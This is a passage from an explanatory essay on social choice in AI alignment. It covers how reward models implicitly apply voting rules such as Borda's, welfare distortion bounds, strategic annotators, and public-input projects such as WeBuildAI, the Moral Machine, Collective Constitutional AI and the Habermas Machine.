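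If privacy is a right, the charity has to rule out publication before it ranks the remaining options. It then needs another way to decide which rights people have and what to do when rights conflict. Respecting rights can also lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another available one, as in Sen's example of the controversial book. One response is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. But *Aggregation* also calls it "nosy" to want nobody to be shown instructions for building a bomb, and few people would want an AI developer to ignore that preference.

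Developers can make all these choices without noticing. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) argue that many machine-learning systems already combine people's preferences through their loss functions, often without anyone examining the values involved. An annotator's influence may then depend on how many comparisons they had time to make.

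## What standard AI training does with disagreement

Developers who fit one reward model to many people's comparisons also apply a voting rule, usually without choosing it. Under ideal conditions, that rule is Borda's rule.

Suppose 100 annotators compare three answers to the same request. Sixty rank them A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen one of the other two.

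| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | **0.7** |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A is preferred to B by 60% of people and to C by 60%, yet B has the highest Borda score. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair also ranks B first, with a score of 1.55 against 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, but 60% actually do. If the developer had left out C, A would have had the higher Borda score, 0.6 to 0.4.

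There is a reasonable case for B, since nobody ranks it last and forty people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's rule favours broadly acceptable answers, and that critics think this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. It is harder to defend a result that depends on whether the developer included C, which nobody ranks first.

### Why the fit follows Borda scores

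The theorem holds under two idealised conditions: the developer knows what share of people prefer each answer to each other answer, and the reward model can give each answer any score. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores then rank the answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

The proof looks at what happens when the developer changes the score of one answer, y, and leaves the others alone. The slope of the average loss is proportional to the difference between the model's average predicted win rate for y and its actual average win rate. At the best fit the slope is zero, so the two are equal:

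Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Now replace r(y) on the right with a variable t. The result rises whenever t rises, and it is the same function for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. (The average includes y itself, as a 50-50 comparison. If all answers are equally common, this changes the Borda scores but not their order.)

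In the example, the model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but their average, 60%, matches A's true average win rate.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) and showed that it gives too little weight to strong preferences. In their example, low-income students are a minority who care a lot about hearing of Pell Grants, which are US government grants for students from poorer families. Borda's rule replaces each person's utility for an answer with the share of other answers it beats. An answer that a student badly needs may beat 98% of the others, and one she merely likes may beat 90%, so most of the difference in utility disappears.

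Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, treating the minority's labels as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so taking majority votes first changes the winner to A.

### Paraphrases that change the winner

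A language model often produces many versions of the same answer. Suppose the developer samples five versions of A, four of B and one of C, and people are indifferent between versions of the same answer. The Borda scores are then 0.55 for each version of A and 0.50 for each version of B. If the sample includes two more versions of C, the scores become 0.56 for A and 0.58 for B, so B wins even though nobody's preferences have changed.

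Other rules have this problem in a different form. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% would rather eat at a Chinese restaurant than an Indian one. Somebody then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If each person votes for one option, the floors get 26% each and the Indian restaurant wins with 48%.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposed a correction that gives less weight to an answer with many close neighbours, so adding one more paraphrase hardly affects the scores. But the developer has to define closeness, and two medical answers with nearly identical text may give opposite advice because one contains the word "not".

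### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everybody prefers one answer to another, a reward model that can give every answer its own score never ranks the preferred answer lower. Real reward models calculate scores from features of the answers, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that such models can rank the preferred answer lower.

In an invented example, everyone prefers the answer with more sources when two answers are the same length. When the lengths differ, 75% of people prefer the longer answer and 25% prefer the shorter one. The reward model can only score an answer by adding a fixed number of points per page and per source, and the developer has equally many comparisons of each pair of answers.

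| Answer | Pages | Sources | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 1.40 |
| S | 4 | 20 | 2.09 |

The best fit gives 0.70 points per page and subtracts 0.035 points per source, so Q scores less than P although every annotator prefers Q. The penalty for sources comes from fitting the comparison between S and P. Without it, at 0.70 points per page, the model would predict that 89% of people prefer S to P, which is too many. S has many sources, so a small penalty for each one brings the prediction closer to 75%. Getting P and Q slightly wrong increases the loss much less than overestimating the preference for S.

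Real reward models use far more than two features. Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the result to richer models. These proofs show that the failure can happen, but not how often.

### Welfare that comparisons can't reveal

Suppose 20% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. People choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in scores replaced by β times the difference in their own utilities. A larger β makes choices follow utilities more closely. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF.) If β is 5, the minority choose A 99% of the time and the majority choose B 62% of the time, so A wins half of all comparisons.

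The average utility of A is 0.2, two and a half times B's 0.08, but the comparisons split 50-50. They would split the same way if we swapped the labels A and B, or if nobody cared which answer they got. Collecting more comparisons from more people won't help distinguish these three populations, because they all produce the same data.

The problem arises because the formula is curved. Each person in the minority cares ten times as much as each person in the majority, but their probability of choosing the answer they prefer is only about four times as far from 50% (99% compared with 62%). If the formula were a straight line, the answer with the higher average utility would have the higher win rate.

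Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much welfare this can lose. They define distortion as the highest average utility any assistant could achieve divided by the trained assistant's average utility, in the worst case over all populations whose utilities lie between 0 and 1. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that some population gets half the average utility it could have had.

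If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 5.00 when β is 10. The proof uses populations like the one above, with many answers like B and a single answer like A. Every comparison is 50-50, so a developer can only guess which answer is the special one, and with enough answers the guess is nearly always wrong.

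Noise in people's choices is useful here because it shows how strongly they prefer one option to another. Someone who picks B only 62% of the time has only a weak preference for it. As β grows, people choose their favourite more consistently and this information disappears, which is why the bound gets worse.

RLHF can do worse than the bound. The results depend on whether training limits how far the assistant can move from its starting model.

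| Method | Distortion with no limit | Distortion with a limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF or DPO | Between about β and a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without bound |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

These are approximations for large β. The exponential case has three answers, a, b and c. Nearly all the comparisons include c, although the assistant is hardly allowed to give it, so the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how often people prefer each to c. Most people like a moderately, but b does slightly better against c because a tiny minority loves it. RLHF therefore chooses b over a. In the unbounded case, the sampling also pairs some answers more often than chance would.

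The table shows worst cases, so it doesn't predict how RLHF will perform for an ordinary assistant. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how badly RLHF can do if developers compare answers sampled from the starting model itself. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up, co-written by Haghtalab, whose subtitle calls RLHF "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes, so the top-ranked model may be much less useful to the average user than one further down. Chatbot Arena also shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and Gölz and colleagues warn that such uneven sampling can affect the ranking.

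### Asking each person more

The most direct remedy is to collect more data from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify which types of people exist and how common each is, given some assumptions about the structure of their preferences. A developer could then apply any welfare function. Another result shows that asking people to pick the best of three answers can do nearly the same. Response times may also help, because they carry some information about how strongly people feel.

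This requires the developer to record which comparisons came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that even when each person makes two or more comparisons, their lower bound still applies to any rule that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer in pairwise votes. Borda's rule is one of these, so a developer who collects twice as many comparisons but fits the usual reward model discards the extra information.

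### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the maximin rule to groups of annotators. It sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the assistant to maximise the score of whichever group does worst.

In the opening example, suppose the majority's reward model scores A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and the minority's scores them at 0, 2 and 1. The best assistant by this standard gives A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time, so that its average score is 1.33 for both groups.

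This gives up some total welfare, and a small group with unusual preferences can have a large influence. It also requires someone to decide what counts as zero for each group, because the comparisons don't determine it. For example, adding 1 to all the minority's scores wouldn't change any prediction about their choices, but it would make the minority look better off, and the assistant would give A two-thirds of the time instead of a third.

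### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback does not use reward scores. It treats the choice of an answer as a game in which two players each pick one, and a player's payoff is the margin by which people prefer her answer to the other player's. The solution, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery, is a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average.

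In the opening example, the maximal lottery always picks A, because A beats both rivals. When majorities form a cycle, it chooses among the answers at random, with probabilities set by the vote margins. This happens in the earlier case of 23 ballots, where three voting methods elected three different winners. A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven, so the lottery picks A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%. Against an opponent who always plays A, the lottery loses by one vote when it picks B and wins by seven when it picks C. It picks B seven times as often as C, so the losses and wins balance out on average.

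A short argument shows why this achieves the best possible distortion. For any two answers x and y, the curve of choice probabilities stays below a straight-line bound:

P(x beats y) − 1/2 ≤ β × (L × u(x) − ℓ × u(y))

Here u is a person's utility, L is the slope of the curve 1/(1 + exp(−t)) at t = 0, which is 1/4, and ℓ is the curve's average slope between 0 and β. If x comes from the Nash assistant and y from the assistant with the highest possible average utility, the left side averages at least zero, because the Nash assistant doesn't lose to any other assistant on average. L times the Nash assistant's average utility is therefore at least ℓ times the highest possible average utility, so the distortion is at most L/ℓ. When β is 5, ℓ is 0.0987 and L/ℓ is 2.53, exactly the lower bound.

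This method no longer gives each answer a score, and people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. For open-ended text, developers have to approximate the solution by repeatedly training the assistant against versions of itself. Adding a near copy of an answer can affect the lottery, although adding an exact copy doesn't. The method also doesn't protect minorities. In the example, forty people rank A last and get it every time.

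### More than one answer

Researchers on pluralistic alignment try to keep several points of view instead of reducing them to one score. Halpern and colleagues list several ways to do this. An assistant can show a selection of answers, use the reward model that best fits the user's stated preferences, or choose a view at random in proportion to how many people hold it.

In the opening example, the first would show everyone both A and B, the second would give each person their favourite, and the third would give A 60% of the time and B 40%. Showing both gives users more to read and still leaves them to decide. Giving people their favourite can reinforce what they already think. Answering at random ensures that minority views still appear, but a user who wants A will get B 40% of the time.

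Giving different users different answers can produce higher average utility than giving everyone the best single answer. If half of all users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half the reverse, any fixed policy gives an average utility of 0.5, while giving each user their favourite gives 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this situation. Its method guarantees the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, even if people belong to several groups. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the assistant is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

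The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under this method, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Choosing between four coffees is much easier than writing text, and the method requires the developer to list the groups in advance and know who belongs to them.

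None of these methods helps when one decision has to apply to everyone, as with the charity's yoghurt. Conitzer and colleagues raise this problem with building a separate AI for each group. They note that friends who disagree about dinner can eat separately, but a national government may need a single system for all its citizens.

### Annotators who exaggerate

The discussion so far has assumed that people report their preferences honestly. But by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, under any rule that chooses one of three or more possible winners, someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying, unless the rule always follows one person's preferences.

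Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. One evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6 each. If she answers honestly, the average is 5. If she says 0, the average is 4, which is closer to what she wants. With the median, the result is 6 whether she says 3 or 0. The theorem does not rule out using the median in this way when each person only wants the result to be as close as possible to her own rating.

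With a standard reward model, people can also make their favourite option win by lying about their preferences. In the opening example, suppose 21 of the 60 people who like A best pretend to prefer C to B. B's Borda score falls from 0.70 to 0.595, and A wins with 0.60. The people lying need to know roughly how others will vote. Most paid annotators have little reason to bother, but a company whose product appears in the answers might.

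Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2026) extended the median to RLHF in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method estimates each annotator's preferences separately from that annotator's comparisons and takes the median, so annotators gain almost nothing by lying. As with the median of ratings, an annotator who feels very strongly has no more effect than one who feels mildly.

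In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examine how an assistant's choices affect each person. They assume that each person values an option as a weighted sum of its features. The assistant's "impact" is how much more or less of each feature it delivers than a random choice between two options would. For example, an assistant might save drivers 10 minutes per delivery and send 5 fewer crates to neglected districts. A driver who values a minute at 1 and crates at 0 gains 10. A resident who values a crate at 2 and minutes at 0 loses 10.

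Each person's welfare is their own weights multiplied by this list, which makes the mathematics much simpler. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this setup to study random dictatorship, where each decision follows the wishes of one person drawn at random. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, because a lie only matters when the liar is drawn, and then it hurts the liar. A single trained model can closely approximate the results on average. But the welfare loss has no upper limit in the worst case, where a small group with very strong preferences faces a large majority that mildly prefers the opposite.

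Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF has the same average impact as picking a random annotator for each question and following their choice, provided the questions in training resemble those in use. If honest annotators always choose the option they prefer, nobody can gain by lying. This depends on how the assistant uses its scores. Their assistant picks between two options with probabilities that follow the fitted scores, so each honest vote moves it slightly towards what the voter wants. The 21 liars succeed when training instead pushes the assistant to give only the top-scoring answer, because then a small change in the scores can switch the result completely.

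They also propose maximising total welfare subject to a floor for each person. This reduces to maximising a weighted sum of welfare, with extra weight for anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. They tested it on the preferences of 2,387 people about chatbot answers. Standard RLHF, maximising total welfare and random dictatorship each left some of these people worse off than random choices would have. A floor removed those harms but reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people, which made everybody else considerably worse off.

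In Wojtowicz and colleagues' data on food distribution and kidney allocation, people mostly disagreed about how much each feature matters and seldom about whether more or less of it is better. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the possible welfare in all four datasets they studied, so its worst case may be rare in practice. These results depend on having the right features, and the researchers say the error from missing features has yet to be measured.

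### Is training a model like holding an election?

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose their aggregation rule deliberately. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer, to make fewer factual mistakes because a diverse group is less likely to miss something, and to be more widely accepted. One proposal is to have a jury rank each set of answers, combine the rankings with a stated social welfare function, and train the reward model on the result. Another is to train a model to predict how different people would rate an answer, and combine its predictions for a representative sample of the population. The first needs several people for every request, where developers now often use one. The second needs fewer people, but it replaces most of the voters with predictions of their ratings.

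One objection to applying voting theory to training is that voters choose from a short list, while annotators see very few of the answers an assistant could write. Halpern and colleagues add that the reward model is only an intermediate step, so it can satisfy every condition in voting theory and still produce an assistant that doesn't. An and Du argue that the classical theorems' worst-case results can rule out methods that work well on real data, and that a method with good guarantees can fail when people's behaviour changes.

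This objection is a good reason not to apply the theorems unchanged. The Borda theorem assumes an idealised reward model, so a real one follows Borda's rule only roughly. But the objection doesn't let developers avoid aggregation, because a single reward model settles disagreements whether or not anyone compares it to an election. A reward model also has to generalise to answers nobody has seen, so it can rank an answer below one that everybody likes less, a mistake that no standard voting rule makes.

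The analogy with elections is less helpful for deciding who should have a vote. Elections normally give everyone equal weight, and Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether AI developers should do the same, since some evaluators know more than others and some copy their neighbours. I would give a doctor more weight than a random annotator when checking whether a medical answer is correct. I am much less sure she should have more say in how blunt the answer is, and pooled comparisons don't separate judgements about correctness from preferences about tone.

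## Systems that collected and combined public preferences

Since 2017, several research teams have asked members of the public, or the people a system affects, how the system should behave, and have built systems from the answers. They combined the answers using methods that range from Borda's rule to a neural network trained to win votes.

### A food charity where models vote

At 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, dispatchers decide which organisation receives each donation of surplus food. Shops call in with the food, and volunteers sign up on an app to deliver it. On a busy day each dispatcher placed more than 100 donations, often wherever was convenient. Overall, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with the charity on an algorithm to recommend recipients.

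Lee and colleagues had 23 participants: three staff, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. Apart from the staff, the participants had answered an email from the charity, and all but one were white. The people who eat the food had no direct say. The charity had no contact details for them and, in the researchers' view, they knew too little about how deliveries work, so staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them.

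Each participant made 40 to 50 choices, each between two invented recipients. The recipients differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since their last donation, which the researchers had picked from earlier interviews with stakeholders. The researchers fitted a random utility model to each person's choices, and participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who stayed to the end, ten chose the fitted model to represent them and five chose their own rule.

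On 50 new questions, the fitted models predicted 83% of a participant's answers on average, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. One man kept his own rule because he thought a policy should come from principles, although it predicted only 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. A staff member prioritised travel time when she compared recipients, but income and poverty when she wrote a rule. As with the bets in the earlier experiment, her apparent preferences depended on how the researchers asked.

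When a donation comes in, each person's model ranks every possible recipient, and Borda's rule combines the rankings. In *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026) calls this "virtual democracy". People don't have to vote on every delivery, but the models will get some rankings wrong. He defends Borda's rule partly because such errors are unlikely to reverse the order of two recipients if their true scores are far enough apart.

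Each model's voting power depended on its participant's role, an approach supported by all but one of the participants who gave a view. On average, they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. There were only three staff members, so each had about 15% of the vote, while each recipient organisation had 3%. Participants reasoned that the staff knew the whole operation, but this weighting also gave the most influence to the people whose habits had produced the uneven distribution.

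The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with their scores and how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice. Nearly all the participants wanted a person to make this choice, since the dispatcher might have information that the algorithm lacked. One staff member gave the example of a recipient who makes peach pies.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index in the table measures inequality between recipients. It is 0 if all recipients get the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

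| | Human dispatchers | Algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |

Picking recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm could have distributed food more evenly, but it sent more to poorer areas than random choice did.

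Deliveries became both fairer and shorter, which is a little surprising because the researchers had expected a trade-off between the two. Part of the reason is probably that dispatchers, working from memory, tended to choose organisations they had used recently, whereas a computer can check all 380 every time, whoever writes its rules. The study didn't compare the algorithm with a rule that the staff had written alone, so it is better evidence for using an algorithm than for letting stakeholders vote on one.

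The simulation did not test whether anyone would accept a load or volunteer to drive it. The researchers planned a field trial next, but in a lecture seven years later Procaccia still reported results from historical data.

The process also taught the charity about its stakeholders. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips, but one staff member began to doubt this when she saw the volunteers' models. Staff also found that they disagreed about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations. Most participants trusted the charity more afterwards, though one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

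### Choosing whom a car should spare

Lee and colleagues took their method of modelling each voter from a project on driverless cars. The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups the car should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 dilemmas, built around nine factors such as the number of people, their age, their social status and whether they were crossing legally. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones.

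Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to build a system that makes such choices. They estimated how much weight each visitor gave to 23 features, then averaged the weights over all visitors. In an emergency, the system scores each option with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score. They averaged the weights in advance because a car would not have time to run a separate model for each visitor.

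They also proved that once a single averaged model of this kind represents the public, all the common voting rules accept the same winner. The choice of rule stops mattering because the averaging has already settled the disagreements between voters. Suppose six voters prefer A to B by 1 point each, and four prefer B to A by 2 points each. B is ahead by 0.2 points on average, so the system picks B even though most voters prefer A. The points measure how consistently a person chooses, so averaging them gives more influence to people who answer more consistently.

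Cases like this were rare in the data. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. But this test doesn't measure whether the individual models match what people want, and each visitor had answered only about 14 questions, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise from hasty or poorly informed answers to cancel out, but they accepted that 14 questions may be too few for accurate models. They pointed to later work that addresses this by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so each visitor's answers also help to estimate everyone else's weights. That method predicted visitors' choices more accurately.

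The study had two other problems that more visitors wouldn't fix. The sample consisted of internet users who had chosen to visit the site, so it didn't represent any country's population. The researchers had also decided which features to vary. A visitor who thought that a car should ignore social status couldn't say so, and still had to choose between an executive and a homeless person. In 2020 Bigman and Gray gave people the option of treating both groups equally, and most chose it for features such as gender and social status.

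Awad and colleagues didn't think governments had to follow the results. Germany's 2017 ethical rules for driverless cars forbid distinctions by age, which conflicts with respondents' strong preference for sparing the young. They argued that a government adopting such a rule should know it will have to explain the rule when a car kills a child.

### A constitution drafted by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI assistant should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) then used the most widely supported statements to train a model with Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of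 principles to guide training.

The organisers chose the statements using software that groups people by how they vote and multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 30% in the other scores 0.27, whereas one with 60% support in both scores 0.36. As with the Nash product, high support in one group cannot easily make up for very low support in another. Four members of the team then turned the chosen statements into principles. *C3AI* (2025) describes this step as manual grouping and rewriting, so the organisers edited the participants' words before they reached the model.

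About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution did as well as the other on language, mathematics and tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, and it showed less social bias on the nine dimensions they measured. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer.

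According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), one advantage of Constitutional AI over RLHF is that the public can read and debate a constitution much more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. But the article also points out that a public constitution is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this problem, because a large group can't get its way just by outnumbering a small one. However, it protects only those minorities that the software identifies as a group. It also favours statements that few people object to, so the most divisive questions tend to drop out and someone else has to answer them.

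Public votes on a constitution's principles can influence a model only if the model follows those principles. *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models with constitutions follow individual principles. Its experiments suggested that these models follow principles about what to avoid better than principles about what to do.

### A rule trained to win votes

In the systems described so far, researchers chose a voting rule and applied it to people's preferences. For "Democratic AI", Koster and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) instead used a neural network to search for a rule that people would vote for. Participants played an investment game in groups of four, where one player usually started each round with more money than the others. Each player decided how much to put into a shared pot, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

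Suppose one player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the other three have 2 coins each and put in both. The pot grows from 11 to 17.6 coins. The researchers compared their network with three traditional rules, which would divide it like this:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of their money put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

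The researchers built simulated players from records of people's play and trained the network to win their votes. New participants then played under the network's rule and a rival rule, and voted for the one they preferred. The network's rule won a majority against each of the three rival rules. It was similar to the last rule in the table, but gave very little to players who put in less than about half of their money.

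*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews this result alongside the "AI Economist", a system that learned tax policies for a simulated economy. The AI Economist's goal was chosen by its researchers and was total income multiplied by a measure of equality. In Democratic AI the players' votes set the goal, which is an advantage when people disagree about how to define fairness.

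But a rule designed only to win votes needs the support of only a majority. In a group with one rich player and three poor ones, it can win by three votes to one however badly it treats the rich player, and a poor minority would be equally vulnerable. Tacchetti and colleagues also acknowledge that networks of this kind are often harder to interpret than simpler methods. That matters much more for a tax system than for a game, because taxpayers can reasonably expect to know what rule they are voting for.

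### Statements that a group can accept

The Habermas Machine, also from Google DeepMind, combines written opinions instead of choices between fixed options. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about reaching agreement through fair discussion. Each person in a small group writes their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model then drafts several statements that might express the group's view. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method uses these rankings to pick a winner. The participants criticise the winning draft, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it.

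In 2024, Tessler and colleagues reported experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The lead was modest, and the mediators were other participants, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional. The participants' opinions also moved closer together after the discussion. The researchers found a similar result in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members matched the British population on the main demographic measures.

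People who agree on a statement may still disagree about what to do. The food charity's drivers and shelters could all endorse "deliveries should balance need against distance" but disagree about the yoghurt. Convergence isn't necessarily good either, because people may be moving towards whatever the machine wrote most fluently rather than towards the better argument.

A newer approach, generative social choice, produces several statements for a group that doesn't agree. Procaccia describes its two building blocks. The first predicts how satisfied a given person would be with a given statement. The second writes a statement that maximises the satisfaction of, for example, the 20th most satisfied person. With 100 people and room for five statements, the system can write one statement this way, set aside the 20 people who like it most, and repeat the process with the rest. Each statement needs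 strong support from only 20 people, so a sizeable minority gets its own statement instead of a mention in the majority's.

### Has public input reached real products?

Public input has had a small influence on Claude. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, the company said it had added a principle from the public constitution about respecting the rights of people with disabilities. But Anthropic's staff led the writing of the much longer constitution published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts and no public vote.

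OpenAI tried something similar in August 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants the models to behave. The judgements mostly matched the Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted possible changes, adopted some and put off or rejected others. So members of the public have influenced the written rules for very widely used models. In both cases, though, the company asked the questions and decided which answers to accept.

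### Finding out what people think, or deciding for them?

In the research projects, too, participants decided less than the word "democratic" suggests.

| System | What participants decided | What others decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WeBuildAI | How to weigh the factors, and how many votes each group has | Whom to invite, which factors to offer, and each final delivery |
| Moral Machine voting system | Which of two groups to spare | Which features to vary, and how to average the answers |
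| Public constitution | Which statements to propose and support | How to select and reword them, and whether to release the model |
| Democratic AI | How much to contribute, and which of two rules is better | The game and the rival rules |
| Habermas Machine | What to write, how to rank drafts and what to criticise | The question, and what to do with the statement |

One objection to these consultations is that nobody has to act on the results. A company that consults 1,000 people and keeps only the suggestions it likes can still present the outcome as the public's view. On this argument, the results should be more binding.

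In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud propose a different use for these tools. They compare the tools with opinion polls and point out that the setting in which people decide shapes their preferences, so methods of collecting preferences seldom capture them objectively. For that reason, they support using AI to discover what people think, make sense of it and look for agreement, but warn against using it to make binding decisions. They also warn that such tools could gradually take power away from people or be used to justify political decisions after the fact.

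The evidence from these projects mostly supports them. The food charity's staff didn't need to hand any decision to the algorithm to learn something useful about volunteers. The staff member who favoured travel time by one method and poverty by another might have wanted to reconsider before either model bound her. If the Moral Machine's averages had been binding, cars would have had to take account of social status, which most people apparently reject when they have the option.

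But their position doesn't fully answer the complaint about companies. If the public's answers aren't binding, the developer still makes the decision, and may have consulted nobody else. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to publish the results in full, say in advance how it will use them, and explain each departure from them. That would make it harder to consult the public only for show, while still allowing the developer to reject a popular but unjust principle, as Germany did with age.

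### Public input at every stage

All these systems collect people's preferences after somebody has decided what to build. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose making decisions collectively throughout development, starting with whether to build the system at all. Other decisions cover the training data, the labels, the type of model, the measure of success, the values the system should follow and whether it is good enough to release. The authors say a small number of people typically make these choices centrally now.

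They match several of these stages to problems that social choice theorists have already studied. For example, choosing a few measures of success from a long list is like electing a committee, so a developer could use a voting rule that gives each group of voters fair representation. Setting the highest acceptable error rate means choosing one number, so a developer could take the median of people's answers to limit the influence of extreme ones.

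They also suggest tests for a finished system. One is to run it with and without one person's stated preferences and count how often she would have been better off not stating them. Another is to check whether people prefer the answers it gives when it ignores everyone's preferences. Equal treatment isn't enough, because a system that ignores everybody treats them equally. These tests would be useful for the public constitution, where the published comparisons measured bias and ability but not whether the participants preferred the model's answers.

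Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework but haven't tested a procedure for applying it. They accept that most people can't judge technical choices such as the type of model, and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent them. This is sensible, but it again raises the question of who picks the representatives. They add that the voting weights at each stage should be open to democratic decision, which means consulting people about the weights before the main consultation starts.

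The time required of participants could be the biggest obstacle. Lee and colleagues needed four or five sessions with each participant, spread over a year, to collect preferences for one part of one charity's software. Eight of the 23 participants dropped out. A developer who wanted the same depth of input at every stage would need many more volunteers or much shorter questions, and the people with the least free time would probably be the first missing from the results.

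## When a human-AI team can beat both of its members

Suppose the food charity has consulted everyone and settled on an objective. It still has to decide whether the dispatcher, the assistant or the two together should make the decisions. On accuracy alone, using both makes sense only if there is complementarity. If L is the average error, or loss, the condition is

L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI))

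A weaker standard is that the person does better with the AI than without it. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) accept in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that this is still progress wherever people now work alone. But a team can meet this standard and still make more mistakes than the AI alone.

### A hundred predictions

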